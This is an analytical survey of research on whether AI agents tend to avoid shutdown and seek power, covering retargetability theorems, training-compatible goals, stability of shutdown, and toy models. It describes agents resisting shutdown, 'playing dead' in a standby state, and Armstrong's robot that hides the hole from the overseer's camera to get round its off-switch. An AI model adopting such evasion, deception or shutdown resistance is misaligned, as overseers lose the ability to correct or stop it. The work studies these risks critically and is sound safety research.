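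Turner and Tadepalli also prove that the property holds for every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of its options, provided that B contains n copies of A and the shuffles leave the set of options unchanged. In the eight-state graph, the terminal state has three counterparts on the two branches, so for a far-sighted optimal agent at least three quarters of every orbit favours avoiding shutdown, which matches the bound from the direct count. The proof counts only whole copies, so if B has three outcomes and A has two, it gives a ratio of 1 to 1. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the true minimum is 3 to 2.

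The theorem covers so many rules because it doesn't assume the agent is competent. A minimiser avoids the ghost as often as a maximiser does. A rule that ignores its parameter and picks an ending at random gets fruit two times out of three. Turner and Tadepalli's example of a rule that fails the test is one that chooses the ghost whatever the parameter is. So the result depends only on B having more ways to end up in it and on the parameter being able to steer the choice there, not on the agent pursuing anything.

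The theorem's prediction also depends on what the parameter steers. Suppose the player in a game will die unless it climbs down a ladder, and it has five possible first moves. A training process that can be steered from one first move to another tends to produce players that die, because four of the five moves are fatal. A process that can be steered from one final outcome to another tends to produce players that climb down, because most outcomes require being alive. Turner and Tadepalli regard steering over first moves as less worrying and less useful.

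### A learner with five moves

Turner and Tadepalli's one worked example of a learning algorithm uses the player's first move in Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game about exploring a temple full of traps. The example's ladder comes from the game, as do the five possible moves, which are up, down, left, right and jump.

The learner keeps an estimate of the reward for each move and has 100 trials. It explores with probability ε, by trying at random a move other than its current favourite. Rewards are fixed and the learning rate is 1, so a single try is enough to learn a move's exact reward. After the last trial, the learner settles on the move with the highest estimate. If it ever tries the best move, it will settle on it, and the chance of this is at least

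1 − (1 − ε/4)^100.

With ε = 0.1 this is 92%. Suppose "down" has the highest reward, so the learner probably settles on it. Swapping that reward with the reward for any other move makes the learner probably settle on the other move instead. There are four such swaps, so Turner and Tadepalli conclude that the learner is 4-retargetable away from "down".

They treat the success rate as practically 100% without fixing ε, and they allow any starting estimates. Together these are too generous. Suppose the learner starts with a very high estimate for "down" and very low estimates for everything else. It tries "down" straight away, learns its true reward, and from then on leaves it only if it happens to explore a better move. If k moves are better than "down", the chance that it never finds any of them is (1 − kε/4)^100:

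| Place of "down" among the five rewards | Settles on "down", ε = 0.1 | Settles on "down", ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 8% | 78% |
| Third | 0.6% | 61% |
| Fourth | 0.04% | 47% |
| Worst | under 0.01% | 37% |

With ε = 0.1 the claim holds, since "down" is the likelier result only when it is the best move. With ε = 0.01 the claim fails, since "down" is the likelier result for three in five reward orderings and the proposition's limit is one in five. For 100 trials, the claim holds only if ε is above about 0.028.

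With ε = 0.01, the problem is easily fixed by running 277 trials instead of 100. This fits the same paper's conjecture that, under mild conditions, a procedure whose limit has one of these tendencies will itself have that tendency after some finite time. The example also shows that the learner doesn't need to be optimal, but it does need to explore enough that its starting point no longer matters.

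### Montezuma's Revenge without a player

Turner and Tadepalli then consider the whole game instead of only the first move, and ask whether decision-makers tend to leave the first room. They reason about what agents would do and don't train one.

The theorists begin with an agent that maximises the reward of whatever screen it sees at step 1,000, where any screen can have any reward. Outside the first room there are many more possible screens, with different rooms, scores and collections of items. The number of suitable shuffles is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. They don't calculate this number, but it is clearly large. A player who leaves, comes back and waits might end on the same screen as one who never left, so they count such screens as staying, which can only weaken the result. No real agent could be this maximiser, because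 with five moves at each of 1,000 steps, there are about 10^699 sequences to compare.

The paper therefore considers rewards that designers might actually use. The agent gets a fixed number of points for each item it holds at the end, with separate weights for keys, swords, torches and amulets. The first room contains only a key. If an agent would stay there because it values the key most, swapping the key's weight with the sword's should make it leave to find the sword. The key's weight can also be swapped with the torch's or the amulet's, and the paper derives a ratio of at least 3 to 1 in favour of leaving.

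The simplified version of this argument barely depends on the exchange. Turner and Tadepalli imagine an algorithm that can explore three more rooms, and they list the collections of items it could finish with, including a sword and a key together. If both items have positive weight, having both is always better than having only the key, so an algorithm that could find both would leave the first room under every such weighting.

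A real algorithm may not find it. DQN, the 2015 algorithm that combined Q-learning with a deep neural network, had a published score of zero on this game. Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never reached the first key, so its training never included the points for the key or anything beyond it. A final score of zero doesn't quite prove this, but the inference is reasonable. DQN would then have received only zeros and learned the same behaviour whatever reward weights the designers chose, so changing the weights could not get it out of the room. Similarly, changing the reward for being off makes no difference to the robot that starts in the kitchen and never finds its off switch.

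By contrast, Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that records the places it has reached and returns to them, to be retargetable because it explores well in games with rare rewards. From this comparison they speculate that algorithms become more retargetable as they become more impressive. If so, present-day agents would lack a tendency to resist shutdown only because they aren't capable enough to learn how.

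The comparison is plausible, but it rests on one published score and one algorithm's reputation. A direct test would train agents with the same algorithm from the same starting point under each ordering of the weights and count how often they leave. Four weights have 24 orderings, and each would need several runs. The test would measure retargetability instead of inferring it and show whether the ratio is near the proven minimum of 3 to 1.

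### Reward shapes a network without becoming its goal

Even a perfectly retargetable training process might not produce an agent that pursues its training reward. In a footnote, Turner and Tadepalli cite an argument for this that Turner made separately the same year. In the most common training methods, especially those that adjust a policy directly, reward changes the network's parameters. This makes some behaviour more likely and so changes how the network will act in new situations. The process doesn't require the finished network to represent the reward or try to get more of it.

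Trained agents may not try to maximise their reward functions, which is a serious objection to how people had used the theorems about optimal policies. The theorems count reward functions and describe what would be best under each. If a trained agent isn't trying to maximise its reward function, it may not matter that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In their 2021 paper, Turner and colleagues expected their conclusions to carry over to trained policies, partly because researchers try to push learned policies towards optimality. In a footnote a year later, they concede that they use "reward function" loosely to mean a trained agent's goals.

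Retargetability survives the objection better than optimality does, because it treats the reward function as a setting of the training process that only has to influence the result. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to altering a person's reward circuitry, which would presumably change the person's priorities even if those priorities were never "maximise the signal from this circuit". They label this step speculative. The condition is also very hard to check for a large network, because it has to hold for every member of the orbit and each member would need a separate training run.

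Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, accept the objection that an agent may not learn to optimise its training reward. They assume instead that it learns *some* goal, and they count the goals consistent with its training.

### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar divide the states of an MDP into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in the visited states would have been optimal. It includes the reward function that the designers used and usually many others.

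Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game in which it gets a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" explained the agent's behaviour equally well. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

In Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown setting, the agent reaches a state it never encountered in training and can't get back to any familiar state. It can shut down or do something else. Shutdown is a terminal state, so the agent collects the reward for it once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' model it collects the reward at every step. All rewards are zero or higher.

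For example, suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can shut down or walk into one of three rooms and stay there. A reward received at every step is worth ten times the same reward received once, so shutting down is best only if its reward is more than ten times that of the best room. If shutdown has a reward of 100 and the rooms have rewards of 5, 3 and 1, shutting down is worth 100 and the best room is worth 50, so the agent shuts down. If the rewards of shutdown and any one room are swapped, that room is worth 1,000 and shutdown is worth at most 5, so the agent avoids shutdown.

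None of these states appeared in training, so the swapped goals explain the training behaviour as well as the original goal. The three swaps put the 100 in three different rooms, so they always produce three different goals. Turner and Tadepalli's counting theorem therefore applies with n = 3, and at least 3/4 of the training-compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. In general this lower bound is n/(n + 1), where n is the number of suitable places the agent could keep returning to, so 99 such places would give a bound of 99%.

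A room is suitable if its discounted visits add up to more than one, which depends on the discount rate γ. At γ = 0.5, only a room next to the starting point is suitable. At γ = 0.9, the room can be up to 21 steps beyond that, and at γ = 0.99 up to 458 steps. An agent that looks further ahead therefore has more swaps available, and the guaranteed share rises.

The true share can be far from the guaranteed one, as a count of the 24 ways of assigning four rewards shows:

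| The four rewards, in any order | Orders in which shutting down is best |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 of 24 |
| 1, 3, 5, 100 | 6 of 24 |
| −1, −2, −3, −4 | 24 of 24 |

With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, shutting down would be best for only one goal in 4,000, mostly because the agent receives the reward for shutdown only once. If it received that reward at every step, as in Turner and colleagues' model, shutdown would be best for one goal in four.

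The last row of the table violates the assumption that rewards are never negative, and the result reverses completely. The assumption excludes some goals that people use, such as the usual maze reward of −1 per step.

### What the count assumes about training

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask for work that relaxes them. Besides non-negative rewards and a high discount rate, they assume finitely many states and actions, that the agent learns a goal at all, and that this goal is equivalent to a reward function. Turner's objection still applies to the last two. A network could behave well in training through a collection of habits that don't add up to any consistent goal, in which case there would be no goals to count.

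The proof also assumes that no training state is reachable from the new situation, so that shuffling the new rewards can't affect the behaviour that training has already fixed. But this also requires the new situation to be unreachable from the training states, which isn't among the stated assumptions. Suppose a robot spent its training in a kitchen, collecting a reward of 1 at every step, and never tried a one-way door. Behind the door it could shut down for a single reward of 5 or stay in a room that gives 0.2 at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in the kitchen is worth 10 and leaving is worth about 5, so its training behaviour is optimal, and behind the door it would shut down. If the two rewards behind the door are swapped, the room gives 5 at every step, so the robot should have gone through the door and its training behaviour is no longer optimal. The swapped goal is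 then no longer in the set of goals consistent with training, so the proof can't use it as a case where the robot avoids shutdown.

This doesn't arise in CoinRun, because the player can't move the coin to another part of the level. It also doesn't arise if "optimal in training" means only "better than the other things the agent tried". But it would matter for a robot that never opened some of the doors during training.

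The theorem also requires the shutdown state to be new to the agent. If developers had switched the agent off many times during training, its behaviour would be evidence of how it values being off, and swapping that reward could contradict the training data. The theorem therefore describes an agent that has never had to deal with shutdown, a case careful developers would try to avoid.

### Does training pick goals evenly?

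The theorem's most important assumption is that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set. Without it, the theorem still shows that most goals in that set favour avoiding shutdown, but not that the agent probably has such a goal.

The proof still gives a bound when goals are not all equally likely. If each goal that favours shutdown is k times as likely as each of its swapped versions, the share of agents that avoid shutdown is at least n/(n + k), where n is the number of rooms. With three rooms, this bound falls to one half at k = 3. With 99 rooms, it falls to one half only at k = 99. The theorem therefore requires only that training have no strong preference for goals that favour shutdown over the versions with two rewards exchanged, which is a weaker condition than a uniform draw.

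There are good reasons to doubt that the draw is uniform, though they don't all favor the same outcome. Networks tend to treat new situations like similar-looking familiar ones, so a room that resembled the training kitchen would have an advantage over a strange one. Turner and Tadepalli describe another bias when they exclude the case of no reward from their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge. Every policy is equally good in that case, but they expect trained networks to stay in the first room, as such networks do by default.

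*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) considers agents that dislike seeking power in itself, a preference that the count of state rewards leaves out. Such an agent might decline to seek power even when doing so would help with its other aims. If this aversion is as likely as an attraction to seeking power, the theory predicts less about any one agent, although agents might still be more likely on balance to choose the more powerful position. But developers aren't neutral between the two, and the paper allows that agents might predictably end up with values that disincline them to seek power.

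A gridworld experiment could test whether training draws uniformly from the training-compatible goals. A researcher would train many neural networks, differing only in their random starting values, on a task that never enters one part of the grid. Each trained network would then start in that part, where it could press an off switch or settle in one of three rooms. If the draw were uniform, the networks would choose the three rooms equally often and shut down as rarely as an exact calculation over the training-compatible goals predicts. With 1,000 networks, the share choosing each room would typically be within about 1.5 percentage points of the expected third.

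Whether the networks choose the rooms equally often is more informative than how often they shut down. A low rate of shutdown could have many causes, such as a habit of walking forwards, but if most networks chose the same room, the draw would clearly be uneven. The researcher could then repaint the rooms and the switch and repeat the runs to see whether the networks followed an appearance or a location. Testing each network in several unfamiliar places would also show whether one reward function could explain all its choices, which bears on the assumption that it learned a goal.

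The agents would have to be neural networks. In a table of values, such as the one used in Q-learning, the entries for states the agent never visited keep their initial values, so the experiment would only measure how the programmer chose those values.

Krakovna and Kramar ran no such experiment, and they list the random choice of goal as one topic for future work. The CoinRun result shows that a network can learn an unintended goal, but establishing that each goal is equally likely would require knowing how often different networks learn each one.

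### Starting from an agent that does shut down

Krakovna has also approached the problem from the opposite direction. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) start with an agent known to shut down in one environment and ask whether it will still do so in a slightly different one. They represent shutdown by a set of "safe" states that the agent can't leave. The designer chooses these states and can be strict, for instance by accepting only those in which the agent shut down within five minutes.

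Their first result replaces optimal policies with near-optimal ones. Suppose that in the original environment every policy within ε of the optimal value reaches a safe state in fewer than N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy within ε/2 of the optimal value gets there in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, unless it does what they call "playing dead". They measure similarity with a *bisimulation metric*, under which two states are close if they offer similar rewards and lead to similar states with similar probabilities.

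A robot with only a hall state and an off state illustrates the theorem. In the hall it receives no reward and can either wait or press the switch, and in the off state it receives a reward of 2 at every step. With γ = 0.9, pressing the switch at once gives a return of 18. A robot that presses it with probability p at each step gets 18p/(0.1 + 0.9p) and takes 1/p steps on average to shut off. Coming within 1 of the optimum requires p to be at least 0.63, so these policies stop in under 1.6 steps on average. The theorem then guarantees that in a similar enough environment, policies within 0.5 of the optimum stop in under 2.6 steps on average. If the only change is a switch that fails one time in a hundred, a direct calculation shows that those policies take at most 1.3 steps on average. The guarantee is loose here, but it would still be useful in an environment that nobody could solve after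 the change.

If we add a standby state that gives a reward of 2.001 per step and that the robot can leave at any time, going to standby is worth 18.009, slightly more than switching off. The optimal robot therefore goes to standby and never reaches the off state. The extra reward could be arbitrarily small. This is an example of playing dead, because standby is almost identical to off under the similarity measure, but the robot can leave standby and can't leave the off state. Gunter and colleagues therefore need an explicit condition to exclude such policies. A developer relying on the theorem would have to make sure that the real world contained no convincing imitation of shutdown.

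The result also requires someone to know the reward function that the agent nearly optimises. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't solve the problem of an agent learning a goal other than the intended one. They think near-optimal agents for real-world goals are extremely unlikely ever to exist, though near-optimality may be achievable in constrained settings such as chess or Diplomacy.

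Gunter and colleagues' second result takes the trained policy as given and doesn't involve rewards or goals. In its main application, to language models, each state is an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes the text the model has received so far. The actions are the words or word fragments the model can produce, and the policy is the model itself. A model that picks its words at random has some small chance of doing almost anything, so safety here means a high probability of shutting down, not certainty. They prove a bound on how quickly that probability can fall as the inputs move away from those in testing, for example when a user phrases a question a little differently.

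Of these theorems, this one treats trained policies most directly, because it needs no assumption about the model's goals, but it covers only small changes. It also offers no assurance if the policy can tell for certain whether it is being tested, because its behaviour in testing then needn't resemble its behaviour in use. The definition of safety is fairly weak, since an agent can resist shutdown for a while, or influence the people who decide whether to shut it down, and still count as safe if it eventually stops. Gunter and colleagues contrast this with Carey and Everitt's stricter notion of *shutdown instructability*, which requires the agent to shut down whenever someone asks.

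The theorems in the two papers that Krakovna co-wrote give no useful prediction for situations that are only partly familiar to the agent, which deployed agents will often meet. The count of training-compatible goals assumes that the agent has no route back to anything it saw in training, while the stability bounds are informative only when the new environment is close to the old one.

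## Is the example evidence about real agents, or only a vivid picture?

Some small environments come without a theorem, and people use them only to explain the worry to others. Armstrong (2015) built one in *A toy model of the control problem* after Jaan Tallinn, who funds research on AI risk, suggested a model that people could analyse without loaded words such as "consciousness" or "autonomy". The control problem is how to keep an AI system from doing things its makers don't want.

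### A robot, six blocks and a camera

The robot moves on a grid of five rows and seven columns and can push six blocks around. The bottom right square is a hole, and the designers want one block in it. A camera at the left end of the bottom row points along the row toward the hole. A simple program checks the camera's image and turns the robot off as soon as a block appears in the hole.

The robot gets a single reward of 1 when it is off and the job is done, and loses a tiny amount for every step. Because the environment is noisy, one block in the hole earns the reward with probability 0.99. Two blocks raise the probability to 0.9999, and six raise it to 0.999999999999. The robot therefore has a slight reason to deliver more than one block, but the camera would stop it after the first.

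The robot can get around this by pushing a block into the bottom row, where it hides the hole from the camera. The robot then delivers the other five blocks and finally pushes in the hiding block. The program now detects a block in the hole and turns the robot off, as the designers planned.

A robot that can predict how the camera and the program react can work this out in advance, and one that learns by trial and error can find it by chance. Armstrong adds a version in which the robot only pushes whichever block a second program names. That program can carry out the same plan by naming a new block at the right moment. He concludes that the control problem can arise whenever an agent models its environment well enough to include whatever controls the agent, and that the problem is not about consciousness, or even particularly about autonomy.

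The incentive is tiny, however, since the second block adds only 0.0099 to the expected reward. On the board used in the browser version described below, the robot can deliver one block in 3 moves, or hide the hole and deliver two in 11. The longer plan is better only if the penalty per step is less than about 0.0012. The sixth block adds about one ten-billionth, so delivering it is worthwhile only if the penalty is almost zero.

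### Watching an agent learn to cheat

The pseudonymous writer Gwern and the programmer FeepingCreature turned the grid into a web page, *DQN agent in toy control problem*, where visitors can watch a small neural network learn by trial and error. Gwern lowered the reward probability from 0.99 to 0.8 because the higher value made learning very slow. In this version each block also earns its own reward, so six blocks are worth 4.8 on average and one is worth 0.8. In Armstrong's version the difference between six blocks and one is 0.01.

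Gwern wrote that the agent seemed to learn to deliver a block within 3,000 actions and, by 30,000, to push one into the bottom row first, "but it's hard to tell what the DQN is thinking". In *AI Risk Demos*, Gwern is more confident that viewers can see the agent learn the "evil" strategy after perhaps 100,000 trials.

One commenter recalled trying and failing to make the demo deceive, and said that under its rules the best move was to do exactly what the humans wanted. This may be because the board resets after the camera catches the robot, and the robot starts again. If the learner counts rewards from all the rounds, a robot that delivers the nearest block each time earns 0.8 every 3 moves. The 11-move plan earns 1.6, while three of these honest rounds earn 2.4 in 9 moves. Delivering all six blocks would earn reward faster than honest rounds only if it took fewer than 18 moves, and the blocks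 are scattered across the board.

It is unclear from Gwern's description whether the learner counts rewards in this way. The animation doesn't show it either, since a block in the bottom row may have been put there to block the camera's view or by a badly aimed push. Solving the environment exactly would answer the question. The board has only one robot and at most six blocks, so there are fewer than 60 million arrangements, and a computer can list them. Gwern thought exact methods were a bad idea because of a much larger count, about 5 × 10¹⁶, which allows each of the 35 squares to have any of three possible contents.

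### A planner that turns at step 17

Armstrong later made an animated version, *Toy model of the AI control problem*. He simplified the problem until he could solve it by computing the whole table of values with repeated passes of Bellman's recursion. Each pass lets the robot look about one step further ahead.

| Depth of planning | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Moves at random |
| 3 | Crashes itself quickly, to avoid losing more reward |
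| 6 | Delivers one box, and the program turns it off |
| 17 | Blocks the camera and delivers two boxes |
| 20 | Blocks the camera and delivers every box, as efficiently as possible |
| 45 | Follows the best plan from any starting position |

The harmless robot becomes deceptive when it plans further ahead, although its reward stays the same. Armstrong computed the values exactly, so there's no doubt about what the robot is doing. Good behaviour in a short-sighted planner therefore doesn't show that a longer-sighted one with the same reward is safe. However, the threshold of 17 reflects the length of the plan on this particular board, so it doesn't estimate when any other system would start to deceive.

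At depth 3 the robot finds only step penalties and no way to earn the reward, so it ends the episode as soon as it can. This is the opposite of avoiding shutdown, and the step penalty causes it, as in the usual reward scheme for escaping a maze.

Gwern is open about preferring a planner because it is more persuasive. A trial-and-error learner finds the bad plan only after many accidental successes, so a viewer might conclude that somebody would always notice in time and that there is no control problem. A planner with an accurate model could find the plan without trying it first. Gwern also imagines a robot that looks safe until its model includes the overseer, and another that behaves well with 1,000 rounds of search and badly with 10,000. Gwern reports no results for these proposals.

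Choosing an algorithm for the lesson it teaches is reasonable in a classroom, but a designer who adjusts a demo until it shows the intended lesson can't learn from it how common the behaviour is. Uesato and colleagues used 1,000 randomly generated environments, so their results could have differed from what they expected.

### What a demonstration can settle

One grid is enough to refute the claim that a machine must be conscious or malicious to mislead its overseer.

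The grid also makes all the assumptions visible, and Armstrong's readers quickly questioned some of them. One suggested ending the episode whenever something blocks the camera. Another asked why anyone would reward every block when rewarding only one would have been easy. The noisy reward seems to be Armstrong's answer to this, since it makes the designers' mistake a small one. Others said that a penalty for extra blocks during training would overwhelm such a small uncertainty, or that somebody would notice a trial-and-error learner going wrong long before it delivered all six blocks. Armstrong considers letting the overseer predict the robot's behavior by running its program. He says this fails if the robot can also run the overseer's program, because two programs that simulate and react to each other generally don't settle on an answer.

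Philosophers of science who study toy models distinguish explaining how something could happen from explaining how it does happen. On one account, a model can do the second only if it belongs to an established theory. A model of one planet circling a star leaves out nearly everything else, but it can explain why a real planet moves as it does because it belongs to a theory of gravity with plenty of independent support. A model without such a theory explains only how something might happen, however clear it is.

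Whether a small MDP is evidence about a real agent depends on how the agent learns. For an agent that learns with a table of values, convergence proofs cover the algorithm, so Orseau and Armstrong's two-state example explains why an interrupted Sarsa agent learns to stay away from the operator. For large neural networks, no established theory connects a small MDP to what training produces, so the example shows only how such a system could come to resist control.

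### Thorstad on the missing premise

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the theorems leave the same gap. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five objections, and his 2026 paper develops two of them and adds a third. Both papers start from an argument by Joe Carlsmith, another philosopher, which claims that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
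2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity.
6. Such disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports premises 3 and 4. If power helps with most goals, it is hard to find useful goals that don't reward seeking it, and misaligned agents will tend to seek it. Thorstad replies that the argument needs a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that many agents would pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Most people, for example, want some power, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

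He first objects that the theorems establish a different premise. Turner and colleagues' results are about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. Shutdown avoidance matters mostly at premise 5, as an answer to people who say they would simply switch off a machine that was trying to take over. It gives no reason to think the machine would try. POWER gives no such reason either, because an agent with high POWER is well placed to pursue its goals, which might be saving whales or drinking green tea.

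The best reply is that the shutdown result doesn't assume a hostile agent. The robot whose only goal is to be in the kitchen still avoids the switch, which is a problem for anyone who needs to correct it. This supports a worry about losing control of one machine, but the argument for disempowerment also depends on Turner and colleagues' conjecture about taking resources from others, which the maze experiments support only weakly.

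### Counting sheep

For his next objection, Thorstad replaces the terminal state of the eight-state graph with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step, but it can never leave, and it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the left or the right, so by Turner and colleagues' own theorem, most reward functions make entering Dreamland at least as good as going left or right. With 97 dream states and uniform random rewards, a far-sighted agent would enter under about 97 in 100 reward functions.

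Thorstad says that if defenders of the theorem accept this result, the threat is easy to fix by teaching the agents about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see the dream states as much alike and value them similarly, they give up the counting argument that made shutdown unattractive. When all 97 states have the same reward, the share of goals that favour entering Dreamland falls back to 23.5%, the figure for shutdown in the original graph.

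Turner's answer to other complaints about state-counting applies here too. If engineers did encode 97 separate dream states, an agent whose reward function ranged over them would tend to prefer Dreamland. That concedes the first half of the dilemma, but the fix would work only on agents with such reward functions. It would not work on an agent whose goal is to get coffee, because Dreamland has no coffee, however many states it has.

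This is a good reply, but it no longer relies on the theorem. The agent avoids both Dreamland and the off switch because neither would achieve its goal, which is Omohundro's original argument about the chess robot. That argument applies to goals the agent can achieve only if it keeps working, and counting permutations doesn't strengthen it.

### Would training swap the rewards?

The most important objection is that a result about "most reward functions" may not apply to the agents people build. Thorstad gives the eight states the rewards 3 for shutdown, 2 for L1 and L2, 1 for R1 and R2, and 0 for the start and the two gates. With these rewards, the agent shuts down. If the rewards for shutdown and R1 are swapped, it goes right instead. Of the 1,680 ways to arrange these rewards, only 321, or 19%, make shutdown the single best choice for a far-sighted agent.

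But the agent maximises the rewards it has, and the other 1,679 arrangements have no effect on it. They matter only if it could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad compares this to meeting an old lady at a crossing, where he values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he also lists blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime gets the highest value in three quarters of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four acts. Listing more crimes raises that count but doesn't make him any more likely to have grown up to be a criminal.

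Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't address this objection, because it doesn't model how an agent gets its values. The best available reply uses Krakovna and Kramar's count of training-compatible goals, which allows for some bias in training through the bound n/(n + k). Here n is the number of swapped versions and k is the strength of the bias towards the original values. In the old lady's case, n is 3 and a decent upbringing makes k very large, so the bound is close to zero. The two sides therefore disagree about the size of k, which nobody has measured for shutdown. Thorstad's examples show that k can be large when upbringing or training deals with the choice directly. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem instead covers agents that have never encountered shutdown.

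In the 2024 paper, Thorstad makes a related complaint about the Bit Universe. Its agent strips resources from regions it cares little about, but the designers choose how much it cares about each region. If they gave the region where people live a large weight, the same theorems would imply that the agent brings resources into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares foresaw part of this. They say that even then the agent would push the region to an extreme rather than leave it alone, and that human preferences are too complicated for that to suit anybody. Thorstad finds the claim about human preferences interesting but correctly notes that the theorems don't support it.

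He also suggests that designers could make the agent multiply the value of each action by the probability that people would judge it not to be a moral catastrophe. An action with a value of 100 that people would accept with probability 0.1 would then count for only 10. This could discourage some disastrous actions. But an agent that can change what people would accept has an incentive to do so, much like the system that gained clicks by making its readers angry.

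### Simple models and moral machines

Two more objections from 2024 concern the kind of agent the theorems describe. Thorstad says the theorems treat machines as clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with simple reinforcement learning, which psychologists consider inadequate even for human thought. He also says many theorems leave out moral understanding and moral motivation.

An optimal policy, though, describes only what an agent does, so any amount of sophisticated thought could lie behind the behaviour. The counts don't exclude moral agents either. A reward function that heavily penalises every state in which people come to harm is counted in its orbit like any other. It gets no extra weight, so this complaint reduces to the earlier one about which goals are likely.

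As some evidence on that point, Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that a language model can recognise a disastrous reading of its instructions, which the agents in small MDPs can't do. But it was one answer about a hypothetical plan, and it doesn't establish what a model would do in a long task where the harmful route was less obvious. Thorstad himself distinguishes understanding that something is wrong from being motivated to avoid it.

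### More power, but only sometimes comparable

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends part of the claim with a more general model. The agent moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events and tries to maximize the expected utility of the final outcomes. Its goal need not be a sum of rewards for states. The model represents ignorance about that goal with a random utility function. Every outcome is equally likely to get any given score, no goal is impossible, and the agent is not indifferent to everything.

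Power here means the range of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Tarsney uses this to explain why survival is useful. A dead agent can only do nothing, which a living agent can also do.

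These comparisons are reliable but rarely available, because real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. In a four-outcome version of his counterexample, the agent in one position can veto an outcome, and one of the other three happens at random. In the other position, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the rest.

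| What the agent wants | Veto one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are fine (1), one is terrible (0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is wonderful (1), three are worthless (0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the veto, and one that is hard to please wants the boost. If the four utilities are independent and uniform, each position is better exactly half the time. Without knowing more about the agent's goals, we can't call either position more powerful in a sense that predicts which one the agent will choose.

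Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem because no expected-utility maximiser can do better, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 0.6 from a quiet life, and an attempt to gain absolute power would yield 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The agent makes the attempt if the chance of success is above 60%. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict little about agents in a world like ours, where nobody can get that far and trying means giving up a lot.

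Tarsney notes that seeking power need not mean taking it from others. If several friends order a pizza and each would agree to any suggestion, every one of them has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict starts when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, but he points out that even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough to worry about.

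### How weak could the tendency be?

Gallow also uses decision theory and random desires in *Instrumental Divergence*, but he is more sceptical. He finds that rational agents are biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping their present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards self-preservation as such. He writes, in a line quoted in Clark's *The Veto Variable* (2026), that we shouldn't give better than even odds to such an agent making choices that promote its survival.

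The preference for more choices can also conflict with the preference for leaving less to chance. Suppose an agent can take one outcome now or move to a position where it will choose between two others. If all three outcomes are certain and have independent uniform utilities, moving on is better with probability 2/3. If each of the later options is instead a coin toss between two outcomes, the probability falls to 62%. If each is a lottery over a great many outcomes, both lotteries are worth about 1/2, so the probability is about 50%. Gallow says he has no idea which preference will be stronger in a particular decision.

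Gallow assumes that how much an agent likes one possible world is unrelated to how much it likes another. This makes lotteries over many worlds almost equally attractive to the agent, which weakens its reason to keep options open. Real goals usually treat similar worlds similarly, so an agent that wants coffee could still strongly prefer a lottery over worlds that all contain plenty of it. Dropping the assumption could strengthen or weaken the reason to keep options open, however, since an agent whose goals are already nearly satisfied has little use for more choices.

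### What later papers say the small results show

Clark argues that, for most kinds of goal, an agent sure of its goal and its own competence does better when people are less likely to override it. He presents the earlier theorems as background and calls power-seeking "proven or measured in the settings where proof and measurement are currently possible". Those settings are optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, learned goals under training-compatibility assumptions, and gridworld-sized reinforcement-learning environments.

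"Proven" is fair for optimal policies, although Turner and colleagues' result requires symmetry in the environment, not in the distribution of rewards. For learned goals, the conclusion about what an agent will probably do also depends on Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that the goal is drawn at random, and Clark notes that their result involves no experiment.

The word "measured" is less accurate. Clark supports it by citing POWERplay, the package used for the maze experiments, but those experiments measured an incentive, not the behaviour of trained agents.

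Clark adds that he claims "no more than that". He says it is an open question whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as a cost, and he mentions Turner's own warning against drawing conclusions about trained policies from optimal ones. He is bolder in his introduction, where he promises a survey showing that power-seeking and several other tendencies are "measurable, predictable, and in some cases emergent properties of current systems". That may well be true of some of the other tendencies, but none of the power-seeking results he lists comes from a current system. His main argument doesn't need those results, since he derives the cost of being overridden directly from the agent's need to keep working and keep its goal.

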